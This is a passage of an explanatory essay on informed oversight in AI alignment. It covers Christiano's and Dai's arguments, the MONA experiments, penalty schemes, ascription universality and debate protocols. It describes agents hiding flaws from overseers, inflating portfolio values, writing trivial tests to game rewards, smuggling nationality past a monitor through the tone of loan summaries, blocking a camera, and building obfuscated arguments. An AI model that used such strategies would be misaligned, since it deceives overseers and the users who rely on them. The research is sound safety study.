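Dai had assumed a different kind of overseer, one that would approve of an action only if it could itself foresee good consequences, as in Christiano's earlier proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an overseer would give the guard no credit just because the logs later showed no attack. Christiano replied that an agent trained on past data might predict benefits that its overseer could not. If the overseer gave no credit for those benefits, the agent would have no reason to use its understanding to achieve them, and it would be less useful than a rival trained on results. But if the overseer rewarded results, the agent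 could earn the reward by making the results look good.

Dai also pointed out that people can make this mistake without an AI agent. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try several defences, one of which happens to mislead the detector into reporting no attack. They would then use that defence more often. Dai is right that relying on past success is risky for anyone, but an agent adds to the risk because it can learn how the detector works and search for actions that mislead it, rather than finding one by chance.

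### Contrived examples and real stakes

Dai told Christiano that he had never really understood the motivation for the problem, because he was not sure why it mattered whether an AI could create original art. He found the network example more motivating, but passing off a copy as original still did not look to him like the kind of catastrophic failure that alignment researchers try to rule out.

Christiano answered that the reasoning behind the network example applies equally to a user who wants to acquire resources, because the AI can convince them that they have plenty when they have almost none.

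Suppose an AI invests a user's savings and earns its reward from the value on the monthly statement. It holds 10,000 shares in a small company that few people trade, at $10 each, so the statement shows $100,000. The AI then buys 10 more shares at $50 each. If the statement values the whole holding at the latest price, it now shows $500,500, although the AI has spent only $500 more and nobody would buy all the shares for close to that total. An overseer who read through the trades would probably notice manipulation this crude. A more capable AI could spread the effect over many assets and transactions, each with an ordinary explanation.

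The plagiarized essay is a low-stakes example, but the argument needs only an agent that knows of a flaw, an overseer that does not, and a score that depends on what the overseer sees. All three can also be present when the agent controls money or security systems. Plagiarism makes the problem easy to explain because anyone can understand what went wrong.

The complaint that the examples are contrived is stronger. Cryptographers design one-way functions so that nobody can reverse them, and the designer of the oracle model puts the shortcut there on purpose. In most work that people would give to an AI, a flaw could not be hidden so completely. Software comes closer than most, since a programmer can take a minute to introduce a subtle fault that reviewers miss for years. But reviewers do find many faults, and they have tools that work far better than trying every possibility. The cryptographic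 examples refute the claim that a smarter overseer can always recognise a bad output, but they provide no evidence about how often a trained agent would find such a flaw, or how often an amplified overseer would miss it.

Christiano's higher-stakes examples also depend on how long the deception lasts. The investor will discover the problem when trying to sell the shares, and can then change how the AI earns its reward. The network's owner may discover it only after an intruder controls the systems needed to correct it.

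## Remedies that do not look at the agent's reasoning

An overseer that cannot find a flaw in an output might still arrange training so that the agent does not benefit from hiding flaws. It could refuse anything it does not understand, ignore results it did not foresee, have the agent imitate the overseer, or punish the agent very heavily on the rare occasions when it discovers a hidden flaw. None of these remedies requires the overseer to inspect how the agent reached its output.

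### Refusing what the overseer cannot follow

Dai asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. Dai accepted that this would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but thought that was fine because later rounds of amplification would raise that level.

Christiano objected that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers explained how it reduces pain, and a ban on unexplained treatments would have excluded it. Amplification might not solve the problem, because by the time the overseer can explain one such action, the agent may have found more sophisticated ones that the overseer cannot explain. The agent would then be less competitive than a rival whose developers reward whatever works.

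Dai replied that by "understand" he meant only that the overseer could see for itself that an action was good, and that a record of past success would be enough. This looser rule would allow aspirin, but it would also allow the network guard's log-disabling request, which appears to have an excellent record.

Christiano also doubted that the rule had a clear meaning, because an overseer understands many of an action's consequences but not many others. For example, an overseer may understand every word of an email without knowing how each recipient will react to it. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid sending the email, along with almost everything else. A looser version that forbade only actions that look strange would allow the agent to submit a well-written copied essay.

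Another participant described an agent that would get past a loose rule by searching for plans that serve some harmful goal, look good to the overseer and come with an ordinary explanation. Dai expected further training to remove the harmful goal, because a similar agent that cared less about the goal and more about looking good would score higher. The participant agreed that this was true in theory, but pointed out that in practice reinforcement learning does not reliably find the best possible agent.

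A different commenter suggested splitting the overseer's past ratings into 30 parts, training a separate model on every combination of 10 parts, and rejecting any action that even one model objected to. If 20 ratings were wrong, they could spoil at most 20 parts, so at least one model would have learned only from correct ratings. This would take about 30 million models, though the commenter meant it only as an illustration. The method protects against occasional mistakes by the overseer, but if the overseer has approved every copied essay it saw, none of the models would have been trained to object to the next one.

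### Ignoring results the overseer did not foresee

Under a more permissive rule, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be and scores it on that prediction, and the agent gets no credit for what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose each action for the sum of all rewards that follow, so it can learn to give up some reward now to make a later reward easier to get. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps the overseer considers useful.

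In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct. Leaving aside some smaller penalties, the reward was the share of tests the code passed plus a tenth of this rating. Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 1 and the code passes 80% of them, while trivial tests get a rating of 0.7 and the code passes them all. The reward is then 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.07 + 1 = 1.07 for trivial ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step using only the rating's part of the reward, which is 0.1 for thorough tests and 0.07 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests.

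The real agents behaved much like this. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and repeated each method with ten random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent's code sorted the list. The MONA agent earned less of the reward used in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

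Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, about this result in an interview. Trivial tests can be correct, so a rater that judged only correctness would give them full marks, and MONA would not discourage them. Lindner answered that the rating model probably also rated comprehensive tests higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considered the rater a fair stand-in for a person who finds ten identical tests odd without knowing what is wrong with them. The result therefore depends on the overseer at least slightly preferring the honest step.

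The loan experiment came closer to testing a flaw that the overseer cannot see. The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. The agent scored 1 point for making the "correct" decision and −1 otherwise, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

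Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4 overall, while their average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One Welsh applicant, labelled "accept" in the data, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the agent added a warning that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores, which confirmed that they were using nationality. It made little difference to the MONA agents, which scored about 0.4. The researchers ran five seeds of each method.

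The monitor did not cause the agents to hide nationality. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

In the third environment, a simple grid world, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole. MONA agents did not learn to do this. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, it stopped doing so after MONA training.

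These results depend on keeping observed outcomes out of the overseer's score. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the result of that decision became the approval score. The agent soon learned to influence the fixed copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Christiano had suggested letting the overseer observe an action's short-term consequences before scoring it, to help it predict the long-term ones. The loan result shows how using that evidence can bring back the hack.

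Delegating the prediction can have a similar effect. If the overseer consulted a prediction market about a loan summary, traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without saying why. An amplified overseer, which delegates to copies of the current AI, could make the same mistake if it asked them what reward a summary would lead to but not how.

An overseer that relies on its own predictions can still be wrong. Filan raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI writing the first paragraph of a book. The overseer approves the paragraph because it expects the finished book to sell, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Although the training looks only one step ahead, it has rewarded the start of a harmful long-term plan. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to make the overseer think an action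 will turn out well. MONA removes only the incentive to set up hacks that earn reward in later steps.

A copied essay earns its high score immediately, so MONA doesn't discourage it. MONA helps more with the network guard, whose request earns its reward later, through clean logs. An overseer that didn't know about the fault would give the request no more credit than any other routine message.

Training with MONA also lowers performance. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts but proved brilliant. An agent trained on an overseer's approval would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for more capable systems, whose reward hacking developers might miss. They do not recommend it for current systems, because they thought developers could probably detect and correct the hacking. One critic doubted that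 even AI systems that greatly speed up safety research would have long-term hacks that nobody could see, and would prefer that developers sacrifice the same performance for other safety measures.

A follow-up study shows that MONA's performance depends heavily on the quality of the overseer's approval. In the original grid-world data, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the agent hacking the reward in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples. Its best agent did not hack the reward either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath, an independent researcher, trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings once.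 His agent may have avoided hacking only because it had learned to do very little.

### Imitating the overseer

Reward hacking requires a reward, so another option is to train the agent to imitate the overseer instead of maximising a score. Yudkowsky argues that an exact imitation of a person would have the same alignment properties as that person. He was willing to call Christiano reasonably aligned, so an exact imitation of Christiano would be too. A system that maximises Christiano's approval might not be, because it may find an action that he would approve of but would never have taken himself.

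Christiano agrees that human-level reasoning would be good enough if nobody else were building AI systems that reason better. If others are building them, he thinks the difficulty is more about facts, such as whether people still understand and control their situation, than about moral judgement. He therefore wants the agent to learn from an amplified overseer.

But an amplified overseer may be too capable for the agent to imitate. Christiano sees this as a serious problem, because the agent's closest imitation may not give good results. Suppose a team of a person and many copies of an AI spends hours checking company accounts, and 95% of its reports conclude that the accounts are sound. A small agent that cannot do the checks can match the team's conclusion 95% of the time by always writing that the accounts are sound. A report admitting that the agent had not done the checks would be more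 useful, but it would never match the team's. Imitation works here only if the measure of closeness counts an honest admission as closer to the team's work than an unsupported conclusion.

Dai suggested that the overseer simplify its work for the agent, as a teacher does for a child. The overseer would gradually make its demonstrations harder, and when the agent stopped learning, it would go back and try teaching the same skill another way. Dai says he received no reply to this suggestion. In the audit, the overseer could demonstrate a short check that the agent can manage and state what the check leaves out. The agent would then be honest about its limits, but its audits would be less thorough.

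Scoring also lets an agent do better than an expert, whereas a perfect imitator can only equal the expert it copies. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if MONA's approval score equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after each action, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and covers only measured reward.

Even where the agent can match the overseer, Christiano would still want informed oversight to catch harmful reasoning that appears only on inputs outside training. Imitation can also pass on the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer runs a large search and chooses a bad plan that looks good, the agent may learn a quick way to find the same plan. In doing so, it may learn facts about the plan that the overseer never noticed.

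One researcher told Dai that he would use imitation to teach the agent its answers and a separate oversight signal to check that the agent was being open about its reasoning. This made Dai more optimistic, because the agent could then exploit flaws in the overseer's judgement only in that check, not in its answers.

### Punishing rarely but heavily

Saunders proposes to keep scoring but make the penalty for a discovered flaw large enough to outweigh the small chance of discovery. He takes the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishment should be more severe when it is less certain. In the plagiarism example, the overseer compares the essay with a random set of books from the library and replaces the score with a penalty if it finds a match. The overseer does not need to find most copies, as long as it has some chance of finding any given one.

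Suppose a copied essay scores 0.9 if the overseer misses the copying and an original essay scores 0.6. The overseer detects copying with probability 0.01 and then gives a score of −*F*. The expected score from copying is

0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × *F* = 0.891 − 0.01*F*.

Copying is worse than writing an original essay if its expected score is below 0.6, so the penalty *F* must exceed 0.291 / 0.01 = 29.1. At a penalty of 60, copying has an expected score of 0.291, less than half that of an original essay.

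The required penalty rises quickly as detection becomes less likely, as the table shows for the same two scores. The middle row is for an overseer that checks a thousand books from a library of a million, and the last row is for one that tries a single random value of *z* in Christiano's oracle model.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed | Chance that 1,000 copies all go unpunished |
|---|---|---|
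| 0.01 | 29.1 | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 299.1 | 37% |
| 2⁻⁸⁰ | about 3.6 × 10²³ | almost 100% |

Saunders assumed an agent that understands the rule and can calculate these expected scores, so it would never need to experience the penalty. A critic replied that a reinforcement learning agent acquires its preferences only through training, so it has to experience penalties during training. Until it receives one, the agent has seen copying earn 0.9 and original work earn 0.6, so training makes it copy more.

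The critic also estimated that the agent needs a number of examples roughly equal to the variance of an action's score divided by ε² to learn the action's average score to within ε. With a 1% chance of detection and a penalty of 60, the variance is about 37, so learning the average to within 0.1 takes around 3,700 copied essays. If detection is ten times less likely and the penalty is ten times larger, it takes around 36,000.

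Very large penalties can also make smaller differences in reward hard to learn from. Developers often rescale rewards to keep extreme values from disrupting training. If they divide every score by 60, the difference between an essay worth 0.6 and one worth 0.7 shrinks to less than 0.002. Christiano's general suggestion for rare, high-stakes cases is to show them to the agent more often and reduce their rewards to match. An overseer cannot do this with copied essays because it does not know which essays are copied.

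Saunders suggested training the agent on deliberately copied essays with the penalty attached. The critic answered that the agent could not tell whether the overseer punished all copying or only the kinds in the examples. This ambiguity matters most for flaws that nobody anticipated, such as a new way to hide a message. Saunders then proposed that the agent could ask the overseer during training how it would judge particular cases, but he had no concrete system for this yet.

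The penalty also affects honest agents. If an original essay has a 1% chance of a false accusation and the penalty is 60, its expected score falls from 0.6 to slightly below zero. In Saunders's example, an agent chooses between writing an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post. The Shakespeare essay may be more valuable, but it is more likely to resemble an existing book by accident, so the agent writes about the blog post. An agent that is unsure whether its work breaks a rule also has a reason to prefer work whose flaws would be hard to detect. Adjusting the penalty to each action's chance of detection would reduce these effects, but that chance is hard to estimate.

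The method fails when detection is practically impossible. If the overseer has no chance of finding a hidden message in a picture, no penalty can deter the agent from hiding one. In the oracle model, detection is possible but extremely unlikely. If the agent used the shortcut a billion times and the overseer tested one random *z* each time, the chance of at least one detection would be less than one in a quadrillion, so the agent's training would almost certainly be the same as if there were no penalty. An overseer could improve its chances by monitoring which books the agent opens, but the critic pointed out that this brings back the original difficulty of understanding what the agent is doing. A one-in-a-thousand chance of detection is still easier to achieve than a 90% chance, so the penalty could make a weak inspection method more useful.

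### What each remedy gains and costs

These remedies reduce how often the overseer's ignorance leads to bad training, but they don't enable the overseer to identify a particular essay as a copy. Each also has its own drawbacks.

| Remedy | Gain | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse actions the overseer cannot follow | Blocks actions that look strange or unexplained | Loses actions that work for obscure reasons, and misses flaws in ordinary-looking ones |
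| Score only foreseen consequences | Removes the reward for setting up later hacks | Loses good strategies the overseer cannot foresee, and leaves single-action flaws in place |
| Imitate the overseer | Gives no credit for outputs that merely fool the overseer | Holds the agent to what it can copy, and leaves its behaviour on new inputs unchecked |
| Punish rarely but heavily | Can deter known violations with only a small chance of detection | Needs an agent that responds to rare penalties, and makes honest agents overcautious |

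## An overseer that knows everything the agent knows

If the overseer cannot tell a copied essay from an original one, a more direct solution is to make sure it knows whatever the agent knows about the essay. Christiano (2019) tried to define this condition precisely in *Towards formalizing universality*, and called it ascription universality, or universality for short. Roughly, a question-answering system is universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation. He chose the awkward name partly to show that the definition was preliminary, and he hoped that better ones would follow.

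### What a system believes

To compare what two systems know, Christiano first needs a way to say what each of them believes. He takes the overseer's beliefs to be the answers it gives when asked. If it answers that there are probably infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), he counts that as its belief. This method would miss the beliefs of a system that lies or does not understand the language, but that is acceptable for an overseer, because knowledge it cannot report is of little use in an alignment scheme.

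The overseer can't find out what the agent knows by asking it, because the agent may be unable to answer questions or may have a reason to answer falsely. Christiano therefore allows many ways of ascribing beliefs to an arbitrary computation. A researcher could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it believes are good for black. A researcher could also look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the prime number 113327, and would have output 0 if the number had been composite, then it "knows" that 113327 is prime. Researchers can also ascribe beliefs to one part of a program, such as the part that arranges data in memory.

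These methods can reveal knowledge that the agent never states. The copied essay would have been different if the book had been different, so a researcher can say that the agent knows what the book contains.

Christiano uses these procedures to set the standard that the overseer must be better informed than C under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. Nobody would carry them out on a real agent. He does not try to identify one true set of beliefs for C, and he doubts that even a person has one.

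### When one set of beliefs dominates another

No realistic system could meet a definition of "better informed" that required more accurate beliefs on every question, because learning a true and relevant fact can make some beliefs less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, then lowers the figure to 40% after learning that the air pressure is high. If it rains anyway, the first estimate was closer to the truth.

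Christiano instead compares beliefs from the standpoint of an observer, such as a researcher who has to decide whether to rely on the overseer. The overseer's beliefs epistemically dominate the agent's if the following holds for every quantity *X* and every suitable statement Φ:

E[*X* | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[ E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂) ].

| Symbol | Meaning | In the essay example |
|---|---|---|
| E | What the observer expects | A researcher's estimates |
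| E₁ | What the overseer expects | The overseer's estimates, found by asking it |
| E₂ | What the agent expects | The estimates that a reasonable procedure ascribes to the agent |
| *X* | Any quantity with fixed upper and lower limits | The essay's true value, between 0 and 1 |
| Φ(E₁, E₂) | A fact about the two sets of beliefs | The overseer values the essay at 0.7 and the agent values it at 0 |

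The vertical bar means "given". The left side is what the observer expects *X* to be after learning Φ, and the right side is what the observer then expects the overseer's estimate of *X* to be. If the two sides are always equal, an observer who learns what both systems believe will adopt the overseer's estimate, and the agent's beliefs won't change it.

An overseer that has not found the copied book fails this test. In the table's example, the right side is 0.7, but the left side is close to 0 because the agent wrote the essay and the researcher will assume it has a good reason to think the essay worthless. If the overseer finds the book, its estimate also falls to about 0, so the two sides agree.

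Christiano requires Φ to be "nice", which means roughly that it is simple to state and concerns a limited number of beliefs, each within some margin. He restricts Φ this way to avoid paradoxes when *X* depends on what the overseer or the agent believes.

An ideal Bayesian overseer automatically satisfies the equation if it has the observer's starting probabilities and all the information that the observer and the agent have. Real systems can satisfy it too. Dominance also depends on how a system reached its beliefs. If one program calculates an answer at length and another contains the same answer only because a programmer typed in a guess, the observer has reason to trust the first program but not the second, even if the guess is right.

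### Matching the overseer to the agent

No fixed system can dominate every computation, because some computations will always have more sophisticated beliefs than the system does. Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of systems, with one member A[C] for each computation C. Here A[C] is the overseer and C is the agent's computation. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, the answers of A[C] dominate every set of beliefs that a reasonable procedure could ascribe to C.

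Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He compares this with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any other computer's program with a modest slowdown. One of his targets involves HCH, an idealised form of amplification in which a person can pass questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. He hopes that an HCH team with a budget of *kn* could dominate one with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k*. If *k* had to grow with the agent's ability, oversight would use a growing share of the training compute, and the method would stop being competitive.

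In the idealised version of universality, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and the system searches perfectly. It might, for example, be a debate between AI systems that always find the best possible argument. The practical version replaces perfect search with real training, but the overseer may use C itself as a hint. If C trains a neural network, the debaters might share that network's weights and activations throughout training.

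Perfect search makes the plagiarism problem almost trivial. A perfect debater would immediately name the copied book and page, however large the library, and a person would only have to compare two passages. A real overseer that has to find one book among a million needs a hint, such as a record of the books the agent opened.

Christiano does not expect any practical system to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is. He prefers to study the idealised version to learn what universality requires before dealing with the limits of real search. He thought none of the designs he listed was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

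### From universality to good incentives

Later in 2019, Christiano returned to informed oversight and argued that a universal overseer would give the agent the right incentives. The argument rests on three premises:

1. The overseer scores each output with its honest expectation of the true value *U*.
2. The agent chooses the output with the higher score.
3. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's from the observer's standpoint.

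Suppose that the agent chooses output *y*₁ over output *y*₂. By the first two premises, the overseer expects *y*₁ to be more valuable, so E₁[*U*(*y*₁)] > E₁[*U*(*y*₂)]. Let Φ be this inequality, and let *X* be the difference in true value between the outputs. Dominance then gives

E[*U*(*y*₁) − *U*(*y*₂) | Φ] = E[ E₁[*U*(*y*₁)] − E₁[*U*(*y*₂)] | Φ ] > 0.

The observer must therefore expect the agent's choice to be better. This is still true if Φ also includes everything the agent believes about the two outputs, so learning what the agent knows would not change the observer's mind.

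An overseer could know everything the agent knows and still score outputs by some standard other than the user's, so the premise about honest scores requires more than knowledge. Iterated amplification relies on the person and the earlier, corrigible agents for the right motives, and universality does not help provide them.

The premise about the agent's choice is also idealised, because the agent has to predict which output will score higher before it sees any scores. The observer therefore has to trust those predictions as well. This seems reasonable for inputs like those in training, since training rewards agents that predict scores well. Christiano treats bad behaviour that appears only on later inputs as a separate problem.

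Dominance is the hardest premise to satisfy. Even if it holds, the conclusion is only about what the observer should expect, and the agent might still fool the overseer. Christiano thinks this is good enough, because people worry about AI safety when they have reasons to expect something bad to happen. A technique that removes those reasons deals with the worry, though researchers should keep looking for new reasons to worry.

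One of Christiano's examples is an agent that designs a computer with a hidden backdoor, which an attacker could use to take control of it. If the backdoor will work, a universal overseer will know about it too. The agent could still trick the overseer by luck, if its plan relied on an assumption that the overseer considered silly but that turned out to be true. Someone selecting among many agents might well find a lucky one, so in that case he would require the overseer to dominate the whole selection process.

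### Trust depends on the observer

Dominance is a form of trust, so an overseer must know everything the observer knows. Otherwise, the observer will sometimes have good reason to reject the overseer's estimates. In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, a reader gave the example of a random number the observer has just thought of. The reader proposed a weaker condition, under which the observer may keep such private knowledge, but once it has heard the overseer's estimate of *X*, it must learn nothing more about *X* from Φ.

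Christiano showed that the weaker condition has the same flaw. Suppose that only the observer has seen a coin land heads. *X* is the answer to one hard question if the coin landed heads and to another if it landed tails. The overseer knows that the answers are 1 and 0, respectively, but not how the coin landed, so it estimates *X* at 0.5. An observer who learns the overseer's answer to the "heads" question can tell that *X* is 1. The overseer's other beliefs therefore give the observer information about *X* that the overseer's estimate of *X* leaves out.

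People can therefore disagree about whether a system is universal. Engineers at Google might conclude that their AI serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees. Christiano points out that the same is true of any other product the engineers build.

The low-bandwidth overseer poses a more serious difficulty. Its restricted inputs keep the person from using some of what they know, so it cannot be universal from that person's full standpoint. Researchers would have to judge it from the standpoint of someone who knows less. For example, they might show that a person who knew little chemistry would expect the AI to behave well, even though a chemist might foresee an accident. Christiano would find such a result fairly reassuring, but he considers the need for an observer a defect of his definition. He would prefer a definition based on justified belief, but philosophers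 have long studied that concept without defining it in a way he could use here.

### What counts as a reasonable ascription

Christiano does not define "reasonable" ascription either. His guideline is that the procedure for ascribing beliefs must not itself work out the answers. For example, a researcher should not conclude that a program knows Fermat's Last Theorem is true just because it answers yes to every question.

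A critic objected that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a system believes, because the researcher must also assume which mistakes the system is prone to. Christiano replied that he does not need to find the one correct way of ascribing beliefs to a system, since the overseer must dominate the beliefs given by every reasonable way. Including absurd ones does not make the overseer's task harder. Someone could say that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about which sums please God, but the observer has no reason to trust those beliefs, so the overseer dominates them easily. Beliefs are hard to dominate only when C has done real work to make them accurate.

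This works well for absurd claims about what an agent knows but less well for borderline ones. Suppose a program simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. The positions of the atoms determine whether Alice is angry, but it is unclear whether the program "knows" her mood. Christiano assumes that some reasonable procedure would count the program as knowing it, so the overseer must also work out whether Alice is angry.

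### Reasoning that no team of people could follow

Universality would be impossible if some effective kinds of reasoning were beyond any team of people, however large. Machine learning may produce such reasoning, because it selects whatever works, whether or not anyone can explain it.

A good record is not always enough reason for an overseer to trust an unexplained method. Suppose a program has made thousands of statements that turned out to be true. It may be reliable, or it may be telling the truth only until people trust it enough for it to exploit them. Both explanations fit the record, and the program knows which is correct, so a universal overseer must know too.

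Christiano considers several ways a learned program might make predictions. One is to reason from axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying." An overseer that can see the training data could follow the same deductions and find that they predict the data well. It could then conclude that the axioms are probably true and use them itself.

If the program simulates atoms instead, the overseer also needs a bridging hypothesis, which connects the positions of atoms to facts about people. Christiano hopes that finding it would not be much harder than finding the program.

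Christiano's most difficult example is a program that predicts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. It picks the table that maximises a particular quantity while satisfying certain constraints. One entry is the forecast, and the others can be read as beliefs about the world. An argument for why this method works might be much longer than the program and much harder to find, and some successful methods may have no such argument. Christiano hopes that an overseer could still work out what the entries mean. A single interpretation that explains both the constraints and the accurate forecasts may be simpler than treating them as a coincidence.

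He calls this discussion speculative. He worries much more about opaque programs that "just work" than about an agent that designs another agent. In the second case, an overseer that knows why the first agent trusts its design can rely on the same reasons.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

A system could also satisfy the definition by being persuasive. If it searches for the most convincing argument, it may find an invalid one that the observer cannot help trusting. One possible safeguard is debate, in which a second AI system has an incentive to point out the error. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a format in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then judges which gave the most true and useful information.

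Debate was supposed to let people check arguments too long to read. A debater would break its argument into smaller claims, and its opponent would pick one to dispute. They would repeat this until they reached a claim a person could judge directly. Theoretical results supported the idea, but they assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests of debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. The researchers changed the rules to fix several problems. For instance, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

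They could not fix what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither knew where the error was. For example, to defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement S that has a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both S and "if S, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater defends each assertion with two more in the same way, and so on.

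After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and only one is false. The honest opponent knows that F is false but can only say that each assertion is about 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who checks one at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the error.

Some honest arguments look the same to the judge as dishonest ones. They depend on many steps that must all be correct, and a dishonest opponent can claim that there is probably an error somewhere. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. They knew of no clever way to tell the two kinds of argument apart, so the judge had to check enough steps to be likely to find any error.

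Experts often know more than they can prove to a layperson, which is a serious problem for universality. A physicist with years of practice may be justified in being 90% sure of an answer even though an explicit argument for it would be too long to write down. A trained agent may also reach its conclusions in a way that barely resembles any argument a team of people could check.

Iterated amplification has the same difficulty. If a person splits a question into smaller ones that the current agent cannot answer, the result may be wrong, and detecting the error may require checking every smaller question.

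### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. One system, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down further.

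The estimator gives probabilities for the new subclaims, which imply a new probability for the claim above them. The prover gains if this new probability differs from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which one. The estimator assigns each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover disputes an estimate as too low and people then judge the subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average it gains nothing, even though the estimator never found the error.

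The main theorem covers questions for which people could in principle check a proof of the correct answer, whether it is yes or no. The proof must break down into *q* subclaims at a time over *d* levels. For an honest prover to succeed, its argument must meet two conditions:

- Provability: the prover can answer the main question and every subclaim correctly.
- Stability: if the answer to each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

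For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. If a random quarter of those supportive studies turn out to be wrong, only half of all the studies still support the drug, which is no longer a majority. The claim that most studies support the drug therefore has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. A mathematical proof is much less stable. If it has *q* steps and all of them must be right, ρ equals *q*.

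When both conditions hold, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any estimator. For dishonest provers, the theorem needs neither condition. For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

P[the prover's answer is correct] / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. A prover that lies more often therefore has a lower limit on what it can earn.

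A second theorem describes what training should produce if it reaches an equilibrium where the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover's strategy. If provability and stability each hold with probability at least 1 − ε/ρ^(*d*+1), the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error, and a July 2026 revision contains the new proof.

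Prover-estimator debate could greatly reduce the number of debates needed to produce a useful training signal. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, over three levels, a judge who checks one path at random finds a single error about once in a thousand debates. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates.

However, the conditions are demanding. In the same example, guaranteeing that the prover is right 90% of the time requires provability and stability each to hold on about 99.992% of questions. The limit on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. These are theoretical bounds, and real training might do better.

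The method also works poorly for the copied essay. An honest agent must argue that its essay copies none of a million books. Repeatedly splitting the library in half takes about 20 levels, and both halves must be free of a match at each split, so ρ is 2. The honest agent's guaranteed payoff is therefore only 1/2²¹, or about one in two million.

Barnes raised a more general version of this objection when Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She admired the technical work but did not think it solved the original examples. A judge could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to stay safe without also rejecting honest arguments that depend on many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol rejects honest arguments that are too unstable. They suggest that software could check mathematical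 proofs, leaving debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

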